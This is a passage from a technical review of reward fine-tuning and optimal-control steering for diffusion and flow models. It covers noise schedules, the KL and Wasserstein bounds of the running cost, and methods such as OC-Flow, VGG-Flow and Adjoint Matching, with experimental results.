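| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At s² = 0.25 the sampler achieves a quarter of the shift, and its path KL is four times its output KL. At s = 0 the starting noise fully determines the output. The control enters the dynamics as σu, which is then zero, so it can't change the output however large the reward is.

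In this example, dividing β by four would recover the right mean at s² = 0.25. The path KL would then be 8 nats, compared with an output KL of 2. No control can produce these outputs with a lower path KL if the starting distribution is fixed. The fix works here because a linear reward moves outputs from every start by the same amount, but it fails in the example with cats and dogs.

### Learning the starting distribution

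One remedy is to let the starting distribution change and to charge for the change. If ν is the new distribution of X_0, the correct path KL is

KL(paths) = KL(ν ‖ p_0) + E[ ∫₀¹ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt ]

In the first version of their paper, Uehara and colleagues mistakenly multiply the starting term by one half, a factor that should apply only to the control term. Their appendix gives the starting term full weight, and so does Tang, who derives the formula from Girsanov's theorem. In the worked example with s² = 0.25, implementing the formula with half weight would give a mean output of 3.5 instead of 2.

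Tang shows that the problem separates into two steps. The first is to find the optimal control from every starting point x, which gives the value V(x, 0). The second is to choose ν to maximise E_ν[V(X_0, 0)] − β KL(ν ‖ p_0). This has the same form as the original objective, with V in place of the reward, and its solution is the ν* given earlier. The factor exp(V/β) in ν* cancels the exp(−V/β) that caused the bias, so the outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly.

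In the worked example, ν* is N(1.5, 0.75). Starting from ν* shifts the mean by 1.5 and adds 1.5 nats to the path KL. The control shifts the mean by the remaining 0.5 and adds another 0.5 nats. The total is 2 nats, which equals the output KL because the process now keeps the base model's bridges.

For a real generator, ν* has no such simple form. It may have several separate peaks, so a Gaussian whose mean comes from a neural network, though easy to sample, may fit it poorly. Uehara and colleagues therefore train a second diffusion process to produce the starting noise. This process begins at a fixed point, so it has no bias of its own, and its reward is V(X_0, 0). Their method has three stages: estimate the value function at the start, solve a control problem for the starting noise, and solve another for the main sampler. Each new sample must then pass through both processes.

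Errors in the estimated value function also affect the starting distribution. In principle, one can train a network to predict exp(r(X_1)/β) from X_0, but this becomes enormous when β is small. Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the plain reward instead, the same approximation that links guidance to the optimal control. This still gives the right starting distribution if the randomness left in the reward is the same for every start. Otherwise, the error can be large. At β = 0.5, a start that leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability should be upweighted 3.8 times as much as one that always leads to 1, but the approximation upweights both equally.

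### Making the output independent of the starting noise

The other remedy, from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, keeps the starting distribution and uses a memoryless sampler, meaning one for which X_0 and X_1 are independent under the base model. The bias factor E_base[exp(−V(X_0, 0)/β) | X_1] is then the same for every output, so normalising removes it and leaves the tilted distribution. The value function at t = 0 is also constant, because every start gives the same distribution of outputs. The optimal ν is therefore the original Gaussian, so there is no benefit to learning it. At the optimum, the path KL equals the output KL.

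A pretrained diffusion or flow model can become memoryless without retraining, since the same network supports samplers with different amounts of noise. The family that they consider is

dX_t = [ κ_t X_t + (σ_t²/2 + η_t) ∇log p_t(X_t) ] dt + σ_t dB_t

where p_t is the density of the partly denoised samples at time t, and its gradient term ∇log p_t is the score. The functions κ_t and η_t depend on how the model mixed noise and data in pretraining. For the common flow model that uses (1 − t) × noise + t × data, they are κ_t = 1/t and η_t = (1 − t)/t. Every choice of σ_t gives the same distribution of X_t at every time. Extra noise spreads the samples out, and the extra weight on the score pulls them back towards denser regions by just enough to compensate. But the noise also weakens the link between a particular start and its output.

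If the outputs follow N(0, 1) and σ is constant, the correlation between X_0 and X_1 in this flow model is exp(−πσ²/4), so the link weakens as σ grows. The fraction of the intended shift that a linear reward achieves is one minus the square of this correlation. At σ = 0.2, the correlation is 0.97 and the reward achieves 6% of the shift. At σ = 1, the correlation is 0.46 and the reward achieves 79%. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model at these two noise levels and got a biased distribution both times.

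The memoryless schedule is σ_t² = 2η_t, or 2(1 − t)/t for this flow model. The noise is infinite at t = 0 and falls to zero at t = 1, so it removes the starting point's influence while the sample is still mostly noise, then lets the sample settle. With this schedule, the one-dimensional model reached the tilted distribution. For diffusion models, the schedule corresponds to the continuous-time limit of DDPM, so fine-tuning with DDPM avoids the bias almost entirely as long as the noising process destroys nearly all trace of the data. Flow models and DDIM, a common alternative sampler for diffusion models, usually add no noise, so they need to be converted to the memoryless schedule before fine-tuning.

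Other schedules are memoryless too, including all noisier ones, and fine-tuning with any of them gives the tilted distribution if sampling uses the same schedule. The main theorem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues is that fine-tuning must use σ_t² = 2η_t if users are to be able to switch to any other noise schedule for sampling and still get the tilted distribution.

Bridge preservation helps to explain why. A sampler from this family, run backwards in time, turns a finished output into noise, and its drift contains the score multiplied by σ_t²/2 − η_t. When σ_t² = 2η_t, the score drops out, leaving an ordinary noising process that doesn't depend on which distribution the output came from. The optimal process keeps the base model's bridges, so its paths are outputs from the tilted distribution with ordinary noise added, as in a diffusion model pretrained on that distribution. The fine-tuned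 network has therefore learned the tilted distribution's score, which works in any sampler of the family, including the noiseless one. With a different σ_t, the bridges still depend on the base model's score, and the conversion fails.

### How much the bias matters for images

An experiment with a text-to-image flow model suggests the bias is large in practice. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageReward, a learned preference score, with a very weak penalty (λ = 12,500, or β = 0.00008). They sampled each model with the schedule used to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning with σ = 1 gave an average score of 0.009, while the memoryless schedule gave 0.882.

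The σ = 1 model produced more varied pictures for each prompt, with a diversity score of 41.3 against 34.5. But its reward was much lower than the 0.550 of a memoryless run that had almost the same diversity, 40.9, and a penalty 12.5 times as strong. The biased model's lower reward therefore does not seem to come only from staying closer to the base model, which a weaker penalty would fix.

### What the memoryless schedule costs

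The memoryless sampler needs more steps than a noiseless one. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured this on the base model with ClipScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt:

| Sampling steps | Memoryless noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.99 | 26.26 |
| 40 | 24.15 | 28.32 |
| 100 | 27.83 | 28.65 |
| 200 | 28.37 | 28.50 |

In theory the noisy and noiseless samplers produce the same distribution, and with 200 steps they nearly do. The fine-tuning runs used 40 steps, at which the noisy sampler's pictures are clearly worse. The model therefore trains on worse pictures than its users will see, and the path KL measures its distance from the base model sampled with the same 40 noisy steps. The lower quality mainly affects training, because users can switch to the noiseless sampler afterwards.

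The schedule also needs adjusting at both ends. No computer can add infinite noise at t = 0, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add the length of one step to the denominator of 2(1 − t)/t. They add the same amount to the numerator because the control can hardly change the sample when the noise is close to zero near t = 1. The small amount of extra noise made fine-tuning much faster. These changes make the theorem approximate, but they should introduce little bias. In the Gaussian calculation above, the adjusted schedule leaves a correlation of about 0.02 between start and output, so a linear reward still produces more than 99.9% of its intended shift.

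The same condition applies outside image generation. In *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to choose actions for control tasks such as robot movement. They fix the starting noise at a standard Gaussian, penalise the sum of the KL divergences of the denoising steps, and state a theorem that this has the same optimum as penalising the final actions alone. By the derivation above, the two optima match only if the starting noise has no influence on the chosen action. Their sampler is DDPM-type, so the optima should match closely if the noising process leaves almost no trace of the original action, and less well if it stops early.

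## What does the control cost guarantee when sampling is deterministic?

Several methods steer or fine-tune a flow model's noiseless sampler directly because it needs far fewer steps than the memoryless one. They keep the quadratic running cost, but without noise this cost is not a KL divergence, and the optimum is generally not the tilted distribution.

### Why the KL identity fails without noise

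The identity for noisy sampling compares two Gaussians with variance hσ² and different means. As σ falls to zero, the Gaussians shrink to point masses, and the KL divergence between two distinct point masses is infinite. Each model then follows a single path from a given starting noise X_0, so the path KL is zero if the base and controlled paths coincide and infinite if they don't.

A control that enters as σu has no effect without noise, so papers on deterministic control add u itself:

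dX_t/dt = b(X_t, t) + u(X_t, t)

They then maximise E[ r(X_1) − β ∫₀¹ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt ]. With noise, this convention divides the squared control by σ², which is impossible here because σ = 0. Without that division, the running cost has units of squared distance, so β is measured in reward per unit of squared distance instead of reward per nat.

The output KL can still be finite, because the random starting noise spreads the outputs out, but the optimal output distribution can differ from the tilted distribution. If a base model has zero velocity and starts from N(0, 1), its outputs also follow N(0, 1). The control cost of moving a sample from x_0 to x_1 is lowest at constant speed, where it equals ½(x_1 − x_0)². With the reward r(x) = ax, every sample moves by a/β and the outputs follow N(a/β, 1), which is also the tilted distribution. With the reward −½kx², the best endpoint is βx_0/(β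 + k), so the outputs have a standard deviation of β/(β + k), while the tilted distribution's is the square root of that. For k = 99β, the two values are 0.01 and 0.1, so deterministic control makes the outputs ten times too narrow.

### Steering one sample with OC-Flow

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Training Free Guided Flow Matching with Optimal Control*, present OC-Flow, a steering method that leaves the model's weights frozen and computes a separate control for each sample. It draws one starting noise and sets up a control vector for each sampling step, all zero at first. It then improves these vectors over several passes. The objective for one sample is

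J(u) = α Φ(X_1) − ∫₀¹ ½‖u_t‖² dt

Here Φ is the reward, from which the user can subtract a penalty on the distance between the finished sample and the one that the uncontrolled sampler makes from the same noise. The reward weight α plays the role of 1/β. (The paper writes θ for the control.)

Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that any optimal control must satisfy. It introduces a vector μ_t, the co-state, which measures how much a small nudge to the sample at time t would change the final weighted reward. At the end of the path, μ_1 = α∇Φ(X_1). Earlier values come from solving an equation backwards in time:

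dμ_t/dt = −(∇b(X_t, t))ᵀ μ_t

This is backpropagation through the sampler in continuous time, and its solution is μ_t = α∇Φ(X_1), with the gradient taken with respect to X_t. The principle then combines the co-state, the dynamics and the running cost in one function, the Hamiltonian:

H = μ_t · (b(X_t, t) + u_t) − ½‖u_t‖²

An optimal control maximises H at every moment, which gives u_t = μ_t. The optimal control at time t is therefore the reward's gradient at the finished sample, propagated back to t. Unlike in the noisy case, there is no average over possible futures, because each state has only one.

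This condition doesn't give the control directly, since X_1 itself depends on u. Substituting repeatedly can overshoot, so OC-Flow adds a charge of (γ/2)‖u − u_old‖² for changing the control between passes. Maximising H minus this charge gives the update

u ← γ/(1 + γ) · u + α/(1 + γ) · ∇Φ(X_1)

The factor γ/(1 + γ) is below one, so every pass shrinks the old control before adding to it. This shrinkage, known in machine learning as weight decay, comes from the running cost ½‖u‖², whose gradient is u. With γ = 1, α = 2 and a reward gradient that stays at 1, successive passes give controls of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. If the decay factor were 1, the control would grow by 1 at every pass without limit.

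Wang and colleagues prove that J never falls from one pass to the next if γ exceeds a threshold that depends on how sharply the velocity and the reward vary. If the reward has two peaks, the passes can still settle on the lower one, because Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the end point as the global optimum.

### Steering without a running cost

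FlowGrad, a method from 2023, also optimises a control at every step but has no running cost. Wang and colleagues describe it as the limit of OC-Flow as γ goes to infinity, where the decay factor becomes 1. For the step size α/(1 + γ) to stay fixed in this limit, α must go to infinity too, so the weight on the running cost, β = 1/α, goes to zero.

D-Flow, from 2024, leaves the velocity unchanged and optimises only the starting noise. The base model can produce every resulting output, though perhaps only from a starting noise that it would almost never draw. D-Flow does not explicitly penalise such unlikely noise. Wang and colleagues explain that its gradient passes through the whole sampler, which tends to keep changes close to realistic data and may limit D-Flow when the reward favours unusual outputs. The first section's experiment with optimised starting noise showed that this implicit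 restraint is not always enough.

*Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) describes a search over the starting noise for rewards that provide no gradient. The method draws a batch of noises, keeps the best few, and tries random changes to some coordinates of each one within a surrounding box. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures. The objective is the reward alone, so only the frozen model, the box size and the number of trials restrain the search.

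### Results for faces, molecules and peptides

Wang and colleagues first edited 1,000 photographs of celebrities to match prompts such as "old", "angry" and "curly hair". The reward was a CLIP score for how well each edited picture matched its prompt. OC-Flow's average CLIP score was 0.302, against 0.299 for FlowGrad. Its pictures were also closer to the originals, with a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.207 against 0.302. A face-recognition measure of identity was about the same for both, at 0.732 against 0.737.

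The running cost can explain little of this difference. The published settings (a decay factor of 0.995, a step size of 2.5 and 15 passes) imply γ = 199 and α = 500. If the reward's gradient stayed constant, the optimal control would be 500 times that gradient, but after 15 passes the control would reach only 36 times the gradient, compared with 37.5 times without weight decay. Stopping early therefore limits the control far more than the running cost does. OC-Flow's face edits also used the optional penalty on the distance between finished pictures, which directly favours a low LPIPS.

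The second experiment steered EquiFM, a flow model of small molecules, towards chosen values of six chemical properties. A neural network predicted each property, and the reward was the negative of the prediction error. OC-Flow had the lowest error for five properties and D-Flow for the sixth, but the errors depended heavily on the choice of optimiser. The table gives average errors for two of the properties. L-BFGS is an optimiser that chooses its steps using estimates of curvature.

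| Method | Optimiser | Polarisability error (Bohr³) | Dipole moment error (debye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 8.97 | 1.59 |
| D-Flow | gradient descent | 5.75 | 1.64 |
| FlowGrad | gradient descent | 2.48 | 0.54 |
| OC-Flow | gradient descent | 1.91 | 0.36 |
| D-Flow | L-BFGS | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| OC-Flow | L-BFGS | 1.38 | 0.31 |

With plain gradient descent, OC-Flow beat FlowGrad on all six properties. A running cost cannot improve the best attainable reward, so this advantage must come from an easier search.

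Varying the penalty's weight gives better evidence that the running cost preserves quality. Wang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 10 and measured the share of generated molecules that were chemically stable. For the polarisability target, this share rose from 64.4% to 69.9%, while the error rose from 1.38 to 1.56. Stability rose by 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points across all six targets, and the error rose for four of them.

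The third experiment designed peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The base model, PepFlow, generates a position and an orientation for each amino acid. Orientations are rotations, which form a curved space, SO(3), and cannot be updated by ordinary addition. OC-Flow computes the co-state in the flat space of infinitesimal rotations and applies the same update there. The reward was low energy according to the MadraX force field, a physics-based model of the forces between atoms. Over 162 test cases, the average energy fell from −0.195 to −0.263, which is 17% of the way to the natural peptides' −0.588. A stability score that the method did not optimise improved by 8% of the corresponding gap. Diversity rose slightly, from 0.310 to 0.338, but the designs moved further from the natural structures, with the average deviation rising from 1.65 to 2.13.

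Steering each sample separately takes time. OC-Flow needed 217 seconds per 256 × 256 image on an A100 GPU, or 116 seconds with a shortcut that skips some sampling steps. FlowGrad took about as long. D-Flow ran out of memory on the same 40 GB GPU.

### Does the running cost bound a KL divergence?

Wang and colleagues give a proposition in two parts, each of which states that the running cost limits a KL divergence even without noise. The first part assumes that, for each data point x_1, the model's final sample is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ_1. It also assumes that the control depends on x_1 and the time but not on the sample's current position, so that it moves the mean of this Gaussian and leaves the variance alone. The claim is

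E[ ½ ∫₀¹ ‖u_t(x_1)‖² dt ] ≥ C · KL( p(x_u, x_1) ‖ p(x_base, x_1) )

where x_u and x_base are the final samples with and without the control. This is a reverse KL between joint distributions of a sample and its data point. The joint KL is at least as large as the output KL, so a useful value of C would limit the output KL too.

The paper states that C = 1/(4σ_1²), but its derivation gives C = σ_1². In the proof, a constant control of 0.1 moves the mean by 0.1 and costs 0.005. If σ_1 = 0.01, that shift is ten standard deviations, so the KL divergence is 10²/2 = 50 nats. The corrected constant gives a bound of 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005, which equals the cost. The printed constant would require a cost of at least 125,000. A well-trained flow model's final samples should coincide with data points, so σ_1 is close to zero and the corrected bound guarantees almost nothing.

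The second part concerns the outputs alone and uses the forward KL:

E[ A‖X_base − X_u‖ + B ∫₀¹ ‖u_t‖² dt ] ≥ KL(p_base ‖ p_u)

Here X_base is the output without the control and X_u is the output with it, both from the same starting noise. The statement requires "square-shaped data" and a density that is positive everywhere. The proof also assumes that the base velocity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the inverse sampling map, from outputs back to noise, has a slope of at most k. K limits how quickly the inverse map's volume factor varies. The constants are A = (k + K)e^L and B = ½k²e^L.

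The zero-velocity base model satisfies all these conditions, with L = 0, k = 1 and K = 0, so A = 1 and B = ½. Suppose a control moves every sample from x to εx at constant speed, with ε between 0 and 1. Its average running cost is ½(1 − ε)², and the outputs follow N(0, ε²).

| ε | Running cost | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 1.81 | 47.2 |
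| 0.01 | 0.490 | 4.11 | 4,995 |
| towards 0 | towards 0.5 | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 0.1, the left-hand side of the second inequality is 1.12 and the forward KL is 47.2, so the inequality is false. Larger constants would not fix this, because the left-hand side never exceeds 0.8A + B, whereas the forward KL grows without limit as ε shrinks.

The error in the proof concerns the displacement between the controlled and uncontrolled outputs, which Wang and colleagues treat as the same for neighbouring outputs. In the example it varies, and this variation squeezes the samples together. A formula for the output KL shows the effect of squeezing. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, derive it for deterministic samplers:

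KL(p_u ‖ p_base) = − ∫₀¹ E[ u · ∇log p_t ] dt − ∫₀¹ E[ ∇·u ] dt

Here p_t is the base model's density at time t, and both averages are over the controlled model's samples. The divergence ∇·u is negative where the control draws neighbouring samples together. In the example, the first term equals −½(1 − ε²), which is never below −½, and the second equals log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches 0. The running cost measures how large the control is but not how sharply it varies from one sample to the next.

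### What the running cost does bound

The Wasserstein-2 distance, W_2, between two distributions is based on pairing each sample from one with a sample from the other. It is the square root of the smallest average squared distance within pairs that any such pairing can achieve. Unlike KL, which depends on how the probabilities of samples change, W_2 depends on how far the samples move.

We can pair each base sample with the controlled sample that starts from the same noise. If the base velocity is zero, the two samples differ by ∫u dt, whose squared norm is at most ∫‖u‖² dt. W_2² is the smallest mean squared distance over all pairings, so it is at most twice the running cost. In the shrinking example, W_2 = 1 − ε and the bound holds with equality.

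With a moving base model, the velocity can magnify an early push before the sampler finishes. Liu and colleagues allow for this and prove that

W_2² ≤ e^(2L+1) ∫₀¹ E‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt

where L is again the limit on how fast the base velocity changes with position. The constant can be enormous. For a flow model that turns standard Gaussian noise into N(0, 0.05²), L is about 10 and the constant is above a billion. But this is very pessimistic, since the velocity in that example mostly draws paths together. A push grows by at most about 0.1% on its way to the output, so a constant of 1.003 would do.

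A bound on W_2 does not guarantee varied samples. Moving every sample of the zero-velocity model to the same point has a running cost of only ½, although the KL divergence is then infinite. Partial collapse can even be optimal. With the reward −k|x|, the optimal control moves every start within k/β of zero exactly to zero. For k = β, this is 68% of all starts, and the average running cost is 0.26. The tilted distribution for the same reward has a density, so no single value has positive probability. Increasing β reduces the share of identical outputs but cannot bring it to zero.

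Other changes produce only a small KL divergence but require moving samples a long way. Suppose a zero-velocity model's outputs form two narrow clusters 20 units apart, with half the probability in each. Raising one cluster's share to 60% gives a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Under deterministic control, one sample in ten has to travel 20 units, which gives an average running cost of 20. The quadratic cost therefore penalizes changing the clusters' shares much more than losing variety within a cluster.

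### Fine-tuning a deterministic sampler

Liu and colleagues use the same cost to fine-tune a model's weights. In their method, VGG-Flow, published in December 2025, one network learns the gradient of the value function V, and the generator then learns to change its velocity by ∇V/β, which is the optimal change. To speed up learning, the method approximates ∇V by extrapolating the current sample to the end of sampling in a single step and taking the reward's gradient there, so the first network learns only a correction.

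They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, an open text-to-image flow model, for 400 updates. The comparison included ReFL and DRaFT, which backpropagate the reward through part of the sampler with no penalty for moving away from the base model, and Adjoint Matching, which uses the memoryless sampler. The last column gives the FID between the tuned model's pictures and the base model's for the same prompt. FID is a squared Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians fitted to image features, so it is closely related to the quantity that the running cost limits.

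| Model | Aesthetic score | Diversity | FID from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.99 | 23.1 | 212 |
| ReFL | 10.00 | 5.6 | 1,338 |
| DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.8 | 1,518 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.3 | 465 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 375 |

VGG-Flow kept almost all of the base model's diversity, but its reward was also lower than ReFL's. The comparison is fairer on two other rewards, where the two methods scored nearly the same. On HPSv2, VGG-Flow's diversity was 18.4 and ReFL's was 14.1, with similar FIDs. On PickScore, another learned preference score, VGG-Flow's diversity was 20.9 and ReFL's was 17.7, but VGG-Flow's FID was slightly worse. Both methods lost diversity compared with the base model on these two rewards.

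The weight on the control cost was very small in these runs, at β = 0.00002 for the aesthetic score, so the limit of 400 updates probably also helped keep the model close to its base. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their running cost leaves out the divergence term in the KL formula. They suggest that this term stays small in practice because of the way neural networks learn, but they did not measure it.

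In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (May 2026), Guo, Sheng and colleagues also say that their deterministic method does not produce the tilted distribution. In exchange, it avoids the very large noise at the start of memoryless sampling. The method computes the co-state by a backward pass through the frozen base model and trains the generator to match the control derived from that co-state.

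They also replace the quadratic cost with other powers of the control's size, ‖u‖^p/p. The optimal control still points along the co-state, but its size is proportional to the co-state's size raised to the power 1/(p − 1). If one step's co-state is 1,000 times as large as another's, its control is 1,000 times as large for p = 2 but only 10 times as large for p = 4. Higher powers spread the control more evenly over the sampling steps. To save time, the method can also run the backward pass through only the last few sampling steps, where they expect the control to matter most. On FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, using only the last step cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds.

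Guo and colleagues trained this model on HPSv2 and measured coverage, which indicates how much of the base model's range of pictures the tuned model still produces.

| Method | HPSv2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.290 | not applicable |
| DRaFT | 0.458 | 0.080 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.047 |
| Deterministic control, p = 2, last step | 0.413 | 0.376 |
| Deterministic control, p = 6, last step | 0.470 | 0.139 |
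| Deterministic control, p = 6, last three steps | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| Deterministic control, p = 2, all 20 steps | 0.382 | 0.262 |

The run with p = 6 and one step had three times ReFL's coverage and a slightly higher reward, so the control cost helped even at a similar reward. But the run's coverage was still low, at 0.139, and no run in the table had coverage above 0.4. Guo and colleagues also compared deterministic and noisy control directly on SiT-XL/2, a smaller image model. With p = 2 and the last ten steps, the two versions had almost identical HPSv2 scores, 0.316 and 0.319, up from 0.183 for the base model.

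### Adding a barrier

A quadratic cost makes large departures expensive, but a high enough reward can pay for any of them. Some uses need a firm limit, such as keeping a robot's planned path clear of obstacles. In October 2026, Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, added a barrier to the running cost for this purpose. Their method steers a frozen flow model by choosing, for each sample, a control that minimises

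∫₀¹ [ (λ_t/2)‖u_t‖² + ω_t B(X_t, t) ] dt + Ψ(X_1)

Here Ψ is the negative reward, and λ_t and ω_t are weights. The barrier B is finite inside a chosen safe set and rises to infinity at its edge. Like OC-Flow's update, this one combines a decayed copy of the old control with a push towards the reward. It also adds a push away from the edge of the safe set.

The exact optimal control keeps the trajectory inside the safe set, under conditions on how smooth the value function is, how steep the barrier is and how fast the safe set changes. AegisFlow only approximates that control, and the paper warns that the guarantee does not automatically carry over. In a robot task with obstacles, AegisFlow reached the goal safely in 98% of trials, compared with 22% for the same kind of flow model without constraints.

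On the face-editing task, AegisFlow raised the identity measure from OC-Flow's 0.732 to 0.901, with a slightly better CLIP score of 0.309. Most of the identity gain comes from having any constraint. Adding a simpler controller to OC-Flow, one that corrects each step just enough to stay in the safe set, raised identity to 0.920, with a CLIP score of 0.304. Neither kind of constraint directly protects variety, because a model can stay inside the safe set while mapping many different starting noises to nearly the same output.

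## How is a generator trained under a control cost?

The formula for the optimal control requires the value function, which nobody can compute exactly for an image model. Engineers instead fine-tune the generator and define the control as the difference between its output and the frozen base network's. They adjust the weights to raise the reward minus the running cost, using either the reward's gradient or reinforcement learning, which draws many samples and makes the steps that led to the better ones more likely.

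### Passing the reward's gradient back

DRaFT is the simplest gradient-based method. It backpropagates the loss −r(X_1) through all or part of the sampling path, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe. DRaFT-1 backpropagates through only the last step, and DRaFT-40 through all 40 steps of a 40-step sampler. ReFL takes a noisy image partway along the path, predicts the finished image in one step, and differentiates the reward of that prediction. Without a penalty, only truncating the gradient and stopping training early limit how far the model moves from its pretrained distribution.

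Backpropagating through every step takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store the network's intermediate results for each step or compute them again. The adjoint method avoids this by solving a separate equation backwards in time. It also handles the running cost. For one noisy path, the quantity to maximise is

r(X_1)/β − ∫₀¹ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt

The adjoint a_t is the gradient, with respect to X_t, of the part of this quantity that still lies ahead at time t. At the end of the path it is a_1 = ∇r(X_1)/β. Earlier values come from

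da_t/dt = −(∇b)ᵀ a_t − (∇u)ᵀ (σ_t a_t − u)

where ∇b and ∇u contain the derivatives of the drift and the control with respect to X_t. The first term carries the reward's gradient back through the base model, as the co-state did in OC-Flow. The second term arises because a nudge to X_t also changes the later controls, which changes both the final sample and the running cost.

### Adjoint Matching

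The average of a_t over all paths through a point x is the slope there of the expected reward minus the remaining cost, in nats. At the optimum this slope is ∇V/β, and the optimal control is σ_t times it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore turn the control problem into a regression. They sample paths with the current model, compute the adjoint on each, and minimise

L = ½ ∫₀¹ ‖u(X_t, t) − σ_t a_t‖² dt

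The paths and the adjoint are treated as fixed numbers, so the gradient of L flows only through the network's output u. With the full adjoint, this gradient equals that of the ordinary adjoint method, so the method is not yet a new algorithm.

The new algorithm, Adjoint Matching, drops the second term of the backward equation. What remains is the "lean" adjoint:

dã_t/dt = −(∇b)ᵀ ã_t, with ã_1 = ∇r(X_1)/β

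This removes every derivative of the control, so the backward pass involves only the frozen base model. The dropped term contains σ_t a_t − u. At the optimum, u is the average of σ_t a_t over the paths through each point, so the dropped term averages to zero.

The converse also holds. Suppose a control minimises the lean loss given its own paths, so that u is the average of σ_t ã_t at every point. Then (∇u)ᵀ(σ_t ã_t − u) averages to zero, so adding it to the lean equation gives the full adjoint equation without changing any averages. The averaged equation has only one solution, so the lean and full adjoints agree on average. The control therefore also satisfies the original condition, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the optimal control does. Their proof allows the control to be any function, but a network with limited capacity and training can stop at a different control.

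The curved example from the second section shows how the two adjoints differ before training ends. The base model there is dX = dB from a start at 0, the reward is −5(x − 2)², β = 1, and the optimal control at the start is 1.8. Since b = 0, the lean adjoint is 10(2 − X_1) along the whole path. Under zero control the paths end at 0 on average, so both adjoints give an average target of 20 at the start. If the network then adopted 10(2 − x) as its control everywhere, the paths would end almost exactly at 2. The lean target at the start would drop to about 0.001, while the full adjoint would give 10. Both would correctly lower the control. The target at the start matches the control there only when that control is 1.8, because the paths then end at 1.82 on average and give a target of 10 × (2 − 1.82). Training takes many small gradient steps because jumping straight to each new target would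 overshoot badly.

Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward and a backward pass through the base model for every path. An update with 40 paths took 156 seconds on two 80 GB GPUs, compared with 204 seconds for the full continuous adjoint and 35 seconds for DRaFT-1.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also had to adjust the loss. The lean adjoint grows roughly exponentially backward in time, and the noise level is highest at the start, so the earliest steps have very large targets that can outweigh the rest. They capped each step's loss, so a term above the cap contributes no gradient. About three quarters of the terms from the first ten steps exceeded the cap. To save time, each update also used only ten of the first thirty steps, chosen at random, along with all of the last ten. An early step therefore contributed to about one update in twelve for any given path. Leaving out most early steps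 may do little harm, because the noisy version that Guo and colleagues tried on SiT-XL/2 scored only 0.279 on HPSv2 with all fifty steps, against 0.319 with the last ten.

### The image experiment

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method with the flow model and ImageReward score from their comparison of noise schedules, again multiplying the reward by λ = 1/β. They had pretrained the model on licensed 512 × 512 pixel images. They ran each method three times, with a new set of 40,000 training prompts each time, and evaluated it on 1,000 test prompts. They gave the methods roughly equal wall-clock time, which allowed 1,000 updates of Adjoint Matching and 4,000 of DRaFT-1.

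The table gives results for noiseless sampling. Diversity is the average distance between pictures made from the same prompt, measured in the feature space of DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

| Method | ImageReward (trained on) | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.92 | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
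| ReFL | 0.71 | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| Full continuous adjoint, λ = 12,500 | −0.25 | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 0.78 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

With the same λ and in about the same time, the full adjoint raised ImageReward by 0.67, while the lean adjoint, which drops the extra term, raised it by 1.70. Another baseline, DPO, learns from ranked pairs of pictures instead of the reward's gradient. Here it was trained on the model's own samples, and its scores stayed close to the base model's.

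Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 matched DRaFT-1 on HPSv2, beat it slightly on ClipScore and kept much more diversity, but DRaFT-1 had pushed the training reward, ImageReward, considerably higher. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also report DRaFT-1 after 1,000 updates, which allows a fairer comparison. Its ImageReward was then 0.63 and its diversity 38.5, while Adjoint Matching at λ = 2,500 had 0.67 and 39.9. The standard errors on diversity are about 2 points, so the two methods had similar diversity at about the same reward. Adjoint Matching still scored higher on the measures that neither method trained on, with 31.6 against 30.5 on ClipScore and 24.1 against 21.9 on HPSv2, but it took more than four times as long.

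### Did the penalty preserve the diversity?

At the optimum for λ = 12,500, a reward gap of 0.01 between two pictures multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward picture by e^125, or about 10^54. That gap is tiny compared with the ImageReward gain of 1.70 in the experiment. The tilted distribution would therefore put almost all its probability on pictures whose reward is very close to the best that the base model can produce for the prompt. Even at λ = 1,000, the same gap multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

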